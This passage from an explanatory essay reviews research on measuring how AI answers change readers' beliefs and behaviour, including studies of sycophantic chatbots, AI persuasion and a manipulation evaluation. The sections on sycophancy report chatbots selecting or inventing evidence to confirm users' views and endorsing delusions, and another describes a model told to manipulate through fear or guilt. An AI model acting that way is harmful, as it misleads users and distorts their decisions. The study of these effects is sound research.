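Initial ratings from 10 of the 12 models had a significantly different distribution from the human ratings. The KL divergence from the human distribution ranged from 0.085 to 2.57, compared with 0.006 between two random halves of the human sample. No model's initial ratings had a correlation above 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating. The models also changed their ratings more than people did, so using them as readers in a study would tend to overstate an answer's impact.

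The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also differed from people: their ratings were on average more spread out, and they most often chose "strongly disagree". Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at identifying the false ones. A model will give the wrong prior if its answers use facts that the person it is imitating doesn't know.

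These results come from fairly small open models given brief descriptions of each person. Proma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given long interviews reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But an operator who had interviewed each reader at length could have asked for her prior directly.

### AutoDiscovery: a language model as the reader

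Most of these difficulties arise because the reader is a person. A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, and it has no personal stake in the question. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses these properties to automate scientific research. Its system receives a dataset without a research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and then looks for further hypotheses whose results will change the model's beliefs.

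To measure the prior, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true or false. It asks another 30 times with the test results included. It represents each set of beliefs by a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the possible values of a probability, which becomes narrower as the number of answers grows. If k of the 30 answers before the test are "true", and m of the 30 after it, the curves are:

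- prior: Beta(1 + k, 1 + 30 − k)
- posterior: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (30 − k) + (30 − m))

Suppose the model answers "true" 24 out of 30 times before the test and 3 out of 30 times after it. The prior is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 78%, and the posterior is Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 45%. The posterior mean is far above 10% because the posterior combines both sets of answers.

The KL divergence between these two curves is 10.9 bits. If the only states were "true" and "false", going from 78% to 45% would score 0.37 bits. The divergence between the curves also depends on how many times the system asks. If it asked ten times for each curve and got the same proportions of "true" answers, the divergence would be 3.5 bits. Such scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of samples.

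In the original version, a finding counted as surprising only if the mean belief crossed 50%. (Agarwal and colleagues call this a "surprisal", a word used differently here.) A move from 51% to 99% did not count, while a move from 51% to 49% counted in full. This is like the two-action decisions in the previous section, with the same threshold for every hypothesis.

The system organizes its hypotheses as a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the results along its branch. It chooses where to continue by weighing branches that have produced surprises against branches it has hardly explored. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance, with 500 hypotheses for each. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found surprising results 5% to 29% more often than other search methods. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, it did no better than a simpler search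 that always continued from the most promising hypothesis.

These comparisons show how well the system finds what surprises the model, but not whether the same findings would surprise anyone else. To test this, the researchers recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. Of the findings that Bayesian surprise selected, 67% also surprised these experts (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%). When the system instead searched for hypotheses that the model called surprising, the figure was 11%. That is good evidence for measuring the change in a model's beliefs instead of asking it what is surprising. However, the experts found the results selected by Bayesian surprise no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches.

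In February 2026 the researchers revised the method, partly because the measured beliefs were unreliable. In one test, the model gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After the researchers showed it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, its stated belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. Combining the two sets of answers by the formula gave 0.74, and the researchers take this as a reason to calculate the posterior explicitly.

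The 0.74 is also open to question. It is about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51 because the formula weights the prior and the new answers equally. If the facts on the two sides were equally strong, their likelihood ratio would be one, and Bayes' rule for a simple true-or-false hypothesis would leave the belief at 0.96. In the revised system, researchers can choose how much weight the evidence receives, so the size of the change depends partly on their choice.

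Other revisions changed how the system asks for beliefs. A model that leans moderately towards "true" may choose it almost every time if the only alternative is "false", which makes its belief look stronger than it is. The system now offers five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". It also lets the model decline to comment, to separate ignorance from conflicting evidence. Both can produce a mean of 50%, but ignorance should produce a much wider curve.

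The researchers also replaced the KL divergence with the change in the mean, the equivalent of belief shift, because they found it sufficient for guiding the search and easier to interpret. Belief shift isn't a valid measure in Frankel and Kamenica's sense, but it can be good enough for a search, which only has to pick the next hypothesis to try.

### How to test whether measured priors are good enough

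An experiment could extend Danz and colleagues' method to lower probabilities. Their known priors ranged from 20% to 80%, but the largest relative errors in Bayesian surprise occur near 0% and 100%. Researchers could tell participants that 1%, 2% or 5% of houses like theirs have asbestos tiles, ask them to report the probability that their own house does, and then score the same answer twice, using the reported probability and the true one. If the two scores usually differed by less than the difference between the scores of the answers being compared, reported priors would be accurate enough to rank those answers.

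This would test whether people can report a belief, but not whether that belief is stable. To test stability, a control group should give its probabilities twice and read something irrelevant in between. Any Bayesian surprise in this group comes from noise, and an answer has a measurable effect only if its readers score clearly higher. A second group should give probabilities only after reading the real answer. If their posteriors differ from those of readers who also reported a prior, asking for the prior has changed the result.

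Simulated readers need a stricter test than matching a population's average. Researchers would have to show the same answer to real people and their simulated counterparts, then check whether the people whose beliefs changed most were those whose counterparts' beliefs also changed most.

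## When readers do not update by Bayes' rule

An answer can have high Bayesian surprise because it contains strong evidence, or because the reader overreacts to weak evidence. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to compare the actual change in the reader's beliefs with the *warranted change*, the change Bayes' rule would produce from the reader's prior and the evidence in the answer.

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 50% chance that her tiles contain asbestos, and she asks a system that is right only six times in ten. Its answer, "probably asbestos", has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise her belief to 60%. But because the answer is fluent and sounds expert, she becomes 90% sure.

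- warranted: 0.6 × log2(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log2(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.03 bits
- actual: 0.53 bits, as for the same move in the first section

Her actual change in belief scores 18 times as high as the change Bayes' rule warrants, because she treated an answer with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if the ratio were 9.

The difference between the two scores is a poor measure of her error. If she had ended at 40% when the evidence warranted 60%, both scores would be 0.03 bits and their difference would be zero, even though she moved in the wrong direction. A better measure is the KL divergence between her actual posterior and the warranted one, with the actual one first. This is 0.33 bits if she ends at 90%, 0.12 bits if she ends at 40%, and zero only if she ends at 60%.

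Such a gap shows that she gave the answer too much weight, but not why. If she had good reason to think the system was right nine times in ten, she applied Bayes' rule correctly and was mistaken only about the system. If she knew its true accuracy and still moved to 90%, she updated incorrectly. Telling her how accurate the system is would help in the first case but not the second.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes the same comparison for language models. It calls a model sycophantic about facts when the model moves further towards a user's claim than the claim's value as evidence justifies. Calculating the justified change exactly would require knowing the model's initial confidence and the source's reliability, so the paper uses clear cases, where the model should reject a plainly false claim or accept a reliable correction. Researchers could also use such cases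 with human readers.

### Too little change and too much

Laboratory studies most often find that people change their beliefs too little, a pattern the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968 and known as *conservatism*. In the usual experiment, participants know the contents of two bags of coloured chips, see a chip drawn from one of them, and estimate which bag it came from. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) cites a 2019 survey of 21 papers on such experiments, in which underreaction was far more common than overreaction. However, when participants in those studies saw a single chip, it was always fairly strong evidence, equivalent to an answer from a system that is right at least 60% of the time.

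Augenblick and colleagues also tested weaker evidence. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades, and asked for the probability that it came from each deck. Depending on the mix of suits in the decks, the card was as informative as an answer from a system that is right between 50.5% and 95% of the time. Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at an accuracy of about 64%.

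Augenblick and colleagues suggest this happens because people usually know which way the evidence points but can only estimate its strength. Knowing that their estimate is rough, they adjust it towards a moderate strength, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. In support of this, the pattern was stronger in people with lower scores on a reasoning test and in the earlier rounds of the experiment.

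They measure strength by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The formula that best fits their data is:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table applies it to a reader who starts at 50%.

| Accuracy of the source | Warranted posterior | Posterior from the formula | Warranted surprise | Actual surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51.9% | 0.0003 bits | 0.0010 bits |
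| 60% | 60% | 60.9% | 0.029 bits | 0.035 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 83.2% | 0.53 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 88.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.47 bits |

Strong and weak answers therefore differ less in actual surprise than their evidence justifies. In the first row, the reader's error is under one percentage point, but the score is more than three times too high.

The same pattern appeared in a second card experiment with different priors, and among 500 basketball fans who estimated a team's chance of winning. The fans overreacted to baskets early in the game, when a basket is weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to late ones. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed similar errors.

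By this formula, a reader who gets an answer from a system that is right 60% of the time would end at 61%, so the homeowner's jump to 90% is far from typical of these experiments. But the participants knew exactly what was in each deck, while the reader of an AI system's answer has to judge how strong that evidence is from the text and her experience of the system.

### A test that does not require the evidence

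Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what evidence a person has seen, so they can't calculate how much her beliefs should have changed. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that uses only the person's stated beliefs. If she follows Bayes' rule, her beliefs should move, on average, by as much as her uncertainty falls.

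They define *movement* as the squared change in a probability and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. For one answer, a little algebra gives:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2 × old belief − 1) × (old belief − new belief)

A Bayesian can't expect her next belief to be higher or lower than her current one, because if she did, she should already have changed her current belief. The last factor therefore averages zero, and expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The equality also holds when movement is measured by KL divergence and uncertainty by entropy. This is the second section's result that average Bayesian surprise and the average fall in entropy both equal the mutual information.

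This equality fails when readers overreact. Suppose many homeowners are each 90% sure that their tiles contain asbestos, and 90% of them are right. They ask the system that is right six times in ten, but treat it as if it were right nine times in ten. Their confidence rises to 98.8% when the answer is "probably asbestos" and falls to 50% when it is "probably not".

| Reader | Average Bayesian surprise | Average fall in entropy |
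|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Overreacts | 0.37 bits | −0.01 bits |

An analyst who knew nothing about the system could see that the second group's beliefs move a great deal without becoming more certain. Conservatism has the opposite effect, so beliefs move too little for how much uncertainty falls.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found that beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal after they removed what looked like trading noise. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to a national survey of wage expectations. Movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, and simulations in the paper suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain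 this.

Random errors in reported beliefs always add movement, and they also add Bayesian surprise. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that errors of a reasonable size have little effect on their test. Reports from someone who truly believed 50% would have to be scattered over a range of almost 50 percentage points to produce the forecasters' 20% excess.

The test cannot detect a wrong update from exactly 50%, because the first factor in the formula is zero there whatever the reader does next. The homeowner who went from 50% to 90% when the evidence warranted 60% therefore passes, since her movement and her fall in uncertainty are both 0.16.

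Detecting that a reader doesn't update by Bayes' rule also takes many changes of belief, although one long conversation can be enough if the reader's belief swings widely. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes in belief) above 2.07. Four swings between 10% and 90% add up to 2.56.

### Detail, confidence and experience with AI

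In their experiment on how AI responses change people's ratings of claims, Wu and colleagues also varied how many facts, statistics and citations the responses included. Each response expressed low, medium or high confidence, using words such as "might" or "clearly".

Detailed responses with medium confidence produced the largest overall changes in belief. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position.

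These results measure how much readers' beliefs actually changed, and some of that change may have been warranted. A detailed response can contain more evidence than a short one, and readers can reasonably give less weight to a hedged answer if the system hedges when it is likely to be wrong. To separate the effects of tone and evidence, a researcher would need to know how often the system is right at each level of confidence.

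Readers' reported beliefs about a system often stay the same even after they learn whether its answers were correct. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been correct and rated how likely it was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating didn't change.

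The researchers estimated the warranted change by treating a participant's starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier trials, often ten. With ten trials, a starting belief of 70% is equivalent to having seen seven successes and three failures. One more success then warrants a belief of 8/11, or 73%, and one more failure warrants 7/11, or 64%.

Overall, reported beliefs moved about half as far as this benchmark (a slope of 0.49). Among the reports that moved at all, the slope was 0.95. The overall slope therefore combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that moved almost as far as the benchmark. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that the second group learned properly, because selecting only the reports that moved affects the slope. An unchanged report also doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, since she may have changed her mind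 by, say, two points and not thought it worth moving the slider.

The same average shift in belief can produce different average Bayesian surprise, because the score rises more than proportionally with the size of a change. If the evidence warrants a move from 50% to 90%, and half the readers make the full move while the others don't move, the average shift is 20 percentage points and the average surprise is 0.27 bits. If every reader moves to 70%, the average shift is still 20 points, but the average surprise is only 0.12 bits.

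### Agreeable chatbots and Bayesian users

A chatbot can also mislead people who follow Bayes' rule. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident of outlandish beliefs. They simulated a user who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe.

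In each round, the user states an opinion, picked at random according to her current probabilities. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever report will most strengthen her belief in the opinion she stated, even if it has to make it up. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, and the user fails if, within 100 rounds, she becomes at least 99% sure that they are dangerous.

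This almost never happened when the chatbot was always impartial, but it happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its responses produced significantly more failures than an impartial one.

Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which evidence to report. Suppose the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report alarming evidence 40% of the time. A chatbot that always picks evidence that agrees with the user reports alarming evidence unless both pieces are reassuring. Both are reassuring 36% of the time, so the user sees alarming evidence 64% of the time.

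If she assumes that the chatbot chose at random, she gives each alarming report a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The correct ratio is 1.3, because this chatbot would find something alarming 84% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 64% of the time if they were safe. She also gives too little weight to reassuring reports. Each should have a ratio of 2.25 in favor of safety, instead of 1.5, because she hears one only when the chatbot has nothing alarming to offer.

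This ideal Bayesian user applies the rule correctly but has a false picture of the chatbot, like the readers in the third section who trusted a system that always said "yes". Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who suspects sycophancy and estimates how common it is as she goes along. This user was misled much less often. But a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its responses still misled her more often than an impartial one, while she could detect a more sycophantic one. Selected true evidence misled her more often than invented evidence, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

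Correct assumptions about the chatbot limit how often a Bayesian user is misled. When she becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. If she starts at 50%, she will therefore become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous in at most about 1% of the conversations in which they are safe. This limit applies to the average over all the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible, so the rate for one particular chatbot can be higher. The limit is far below the trusting user's 50% failure rate, but even a rate well below 1% would affect many people if hundreds of millions used the chatbot.

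*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a chatbot that generates examples to fit the user's current hypothesis, and a user who treats those examples as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in a population of such users stays the same, while each user becomes more confident of whatever she happened to believe. These users would pass Augenblick and Rabin's test, because their beliefs move exactly as they would if the users were learning. The error shows up only when someone compares their final beliefs with the truth.

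Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence from an AI system.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
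|---|---|---|
| Even numbers at random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour of GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. It also changed their confidence far less than the random sequences did. A small change in belief can therefore mean that an answer left out evidence that would have justified a large one. The task was abstract and had low stakes, and more people dropped out before the final rating in the random group. The exact differences are therefore less certain than the overall pattern.

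Evidence from real conversations suggests that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs involving delusional beliefs, in which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots did not influence users. This is what we would expect from the simulations, though the better fit doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions.

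Later models add further feedback. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes one by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when users are satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. The paper's own question is whether a few well-connected people who understand the problem can stop false beliefs from spreading through a social network.

### Explaining facts the reader already has

An answer with no new facts can still change beliefs by offering an interpretation of what the reader already knows. The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study this kind of influence in *Using Models to Persuade*.

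Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 50% chance that her kitchen tiles contain asbestos. She knows that a previous owner removed the old tiles in the hall and left those in the kitchen, but she has never thought this relevant. An AI system could suggest that he had both rooms tested and removed only the tiles that contained asbestos. That explanation makes what she knows nine times as likely if the kitchen tiles are safe, so her probability of asbestos drops to 10%. The system could instead suggest that all the tiles came from one batch with asbestos in it and that he ran out of money before he reached the kitchen. If that explanation makes the same facts nine times as likely with asbestos as without, her probability rises to 90%.

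Either answer has a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits, but neither gives her new information about the house. If she found both explanations equally plausible, they would cancel out and she should stay at 50%. An AI system that mentions only one of them can determine whether her estimate rises or falls.

The warranted change is hard to define here because Bayes' rule requires her to know how likely the facts are in each state, and she gets those likelihoods from the answer itself. She also can't judge an explanation only by how well it fits the facts, because the system may have devised it to fit them after she described the house. Checking the answer's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both explanations may be reasonable guesses.

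### What the score still measures

An analyst can still calculate Bayesian surprise when readers make these errors, because the formula uses only the reader's beliefs before and after the answer. If the homeowner went from 50% to 90%, her beliefs changed by 0.53 bits, whether she reasoned well, misjudged the system or liked its tone. This is an advantage for someone who wants to know what effect an answer had. A measure based only on the warranted change would score the answer at 0.03 bits and leave out most of its effect on her beliefs.

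But the score no longer indicates how much evidence the answer contained. If a system tosses a coin to choose between "asbestos" and "no asbestos", its answers carry no information about the tiles. A reader who starts at 50% and believes the system is right nine times in ten will still move to 90% or 10%, which gives a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits every time.

The limits on the average score also do not hold, as was the case for the readers who trusted a one-bit system that always output "yes". The total over a conversation has no limit either, because a reader whose belief swings between 10% and 90% adds 2.54 bits with each swing and can continue indefinitely.

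The link to decisions also weakens. Suppose a contractor would charge the homeowner £1,600, and she would pay £2,000 to avoid the harm of disturbing asbestos. She should then hire the contractor if the probability of asbestos is above 80%. At 90% she hires the contractor, and Frankel and Kamenica's formula values the answer at £200. But at the warranted 60%, doing the work herself would cost her £1,200 on average, so hiring the contractor makes her £400 worse off.

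### Deliberation as a benchmark

For many political questions, nobody can say how the evidence should change people's views, because people disagree about what counts as evidence and their views also depend on their values. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing an AI system's influence with the effect of a *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. People may agree that this process is a fair way to change opinion even if they disagree about which way opinion should move.

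Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

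Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction after the policy conversations as it did in the deliberative polls. The conversations about travel had no such effect, so using a chatbot does not by itself explain the match. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment.

Unlike the deliberative polls, the AI conversations didn't reduce polarization. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the conversations. The spread of individual opinions shrank in the polls and grew after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than someone from the other party would, but they didn't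 test this.

A match in average opinion is also weak evidence about any one reader. As Batista and Griffiths' proof illustrates, an agreeable chatbot could push people on both sides too far and still leave the average where a deliberative poll would put it. A difference from the poll isn't necessarily a fault either, because a model might provide a relevant fact that the briefing materials left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large differences individually and advise against training models to match the polls.

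The benchmark also requires a recent poll on the same question. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. No deliberative poll will ever cover a homeowner's question about her tiles, but the question has a correct answer, so researchers can estimate the warranted change from the system's record on similar questions.

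## When beliefs change and behaviour does not

A reader can learn something from an answer and then do exactly what she would have done without it. This can happen in several ways:

- The new belief doesn't cross a decision threshold. A parent who already plans to have her son vaccinated becomes surer that the vaccine is safe.
- The reader has no decision to make. She learns that a day on Venus lasts longer than its year.
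- Habit or cost prevails. A commuter learns that cycling to work would be quicker than driving, and takes the car as usual.
- The belief fades before she can use it. A chatbot persuades a voter in March to support a new railway, but he has lost interest by the election in October.

Frankel and Kamenica's formula for the value of news correctly assigns zero to the first two cases. It can overstate the effect in the other two because it assumes that a reader acts on the beliefs she holds just after reading and picks the option that looks best to her then. Several recent experiments have tested how far people do this after talking to an AI system.

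### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The broadest of these experiments comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model or, in the control group, turned over information cards. The model and the cards both favoured one side. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it a side to argue for but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again.

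In public policy, the scale measured support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, it measured how participants would divide a hypothetical £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one to make the most profit over five years. In health, it measured their preference between two food supplements. None of these is a probability, so an analyst couldn't use them to calculate Bayesian surprise.

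If people started on the side of the scale opposite the one the model or cards favoured, their view counted as *flipped* when it crossed the midpoint. Everyone else's view counted as *strengthened* when it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the nearer end of the scale.

Each domain also had two tests of behaviour, one that required only a commitment in principle and one that cost money:

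- In public policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, they could ask to discuss their strategy with a professional adviser and stake a £1 bonus on it.
- In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts for all three countries combined.

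| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
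| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the share of views flipped was 30 percentage points higher with the model told to manipulate than with the cards, but the share of people who staked their bonus was only 10 points higher. The odds of a flipped view were 3.4 times as high as with the cards, and the odds of staking the bonus were 1.5 times as high. The increase in requests for an adviser was small enough to be chance. In public policy, the same model doubled the odds of a flipped view and raised the odds of signing the petition by a third, with no clear effect on donations. In health, it flipped more views than the cards did but had no detectable effect on either behaviour. The model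 told not to deceive strengthened fewer views on health than the cards did.

Changes in belief were therefore only loosely related to changes in behaviour. Finance had the largest effects on both views and spending, but a large change in views usually came with a much smaller change in actions.

The design of the tests may partly explain the gap. A participant who staked her £1 would gain £1 if her strategy did well and lose 50p if it did badly. This bet makes money on average if growth is more than half as likely as decline. Anyone who already expected growth had reason to take it regardless of the model's answer, so becoming more optimistic need not have changed her choice.

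The way petitions were assigned could make the link between beliefs and behaviour look stronger than it was. Participants always saw a petition that agreed with their final view, and a signature counted only if it was also on the side the model or cards had argued for. Someone who switched to that side therefore saw a petition on which her signature would count, whereas before switching she would have seen one on which it wouldn't. The number of signatures that counted could rise even if the model made nobody more willing to sign.

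The pooled counts also don't show whether the people who changed their views were the ones who acted. Akbulut and colleagues looked for links between particular tactics and each outcome. Participants were more likely to change their views where the model blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour.

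The results differed by country in every domain and on every measure. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants did not differ significantly in more than half of the comparisons between them. In public policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views and to donate.

Participants in India strengthened their views on public policy and health less often than those in the other countries, but were more likely to commit both in principle and with money. How often views strengthened therefore did not correctly predict which country would act most. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they may reflect general differences in willingness to sign or pay rather than differences in the AI's effect.

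### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions rather than invented ones like those in the DeepMind study. Their subjects included nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The two experiments involved 14,779 adults in the UK. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could open a website and sign with their name and email address. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed.

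In the first experiment, people the AI had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had discussed an unrelated topic with it. In the second, which used strategies designed to get people to act, the difference was 19.7 points. The AI also raised average support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, and the correlation between their effects on support and on signing was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

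These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only eight strategies. A measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to detect. And a correlation across strategies doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

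Other results from the same experiments are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. The versions of the AI that participants reported learning more from usually had a larger effect on support for the petition (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but reported learning had no such relationship with signing it (−0.15 and −0.16). Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes, but it was the worst for getting signatures.

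In an exploratory part of the analysis, the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already had. This fits the idea of a decision threshold. An opponent can become much less opposed and still not sign, while a supporter may already agree strongly enough to sign but need some other reason to do it now.

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute went on to compare an AI's effect on donations with that of professional fundraisers. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, or discussed a neutral topic with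 an AI, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral conversation, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave also gave more.

The same paper measured changes in attitude, but in separate experiments on government policy. In those experiments, the researchers told the AI to provide information about the issue, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far it changed attitudes. For the donations, they told the AI to explain what an individual gift achieves, because that strategy had worked in the petition experiments. The donation result therefore shows that an AI can change what people do with their money, but not how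 much of that change came from changes in their beliefs about the charity.

All of these actions were easy and immediate. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donation came out of a £1 bonus that participants had just received. An AI might have a smaller effect on whether a parent books an appointment or a homeowner spends £1,000.

### Votes and investments

The gap between belief and behaviour predates chatbots. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood tested whether corrections of Donald Trump's false claims changed people's minds (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020). The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not measurably change how favourably people viewed him.

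A second paper from 2020, *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, by Oscar Barrera, Sergei Guriev, Emeric Henry and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, reports a similar experiment with 2,480 French voters. Before the 2017 presidential election, some read misleading statements about refugees by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, some read official figures, and some read both. The misleading statements increased support for her. Adding the official figures improved voters' knowledge but did not undo the increase.

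One explanation is that a vote depends on many things, so correcting one fact is rarely enough to make a voter switch candidates. Barrera and his colleagues favour the explanation that a correction also draws attention to immigration, a subject that helped Le Pen. Reading the official figures alone didn't reduce her support either. If their explanation is right, a correction can change a belief in one direction while pushing behaviour in the other. A measure of belief about the disputed fact would record only the change in belief.

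Both studies measured opinions or intentions rather than actual votes. Better records exist in finance, where researchers can compare what investors expect with what they own. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), by Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori, Johannes Stroebel and Stephen Utkus, made this comparison for clients of the fund manager Vanguard. When one investor expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year than another did, she held only about 0.7 percentage points more of her portfolio in shares.

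Standard theory predicts a much larger response. If share prices have an annual volatility of 20%, an investor who maximises long-run growth, like Kelly's gambler, would move another 25% of their portfolio into shares for each extra percentage point of expected return. An investor four times as risk-averse would move about 6%.

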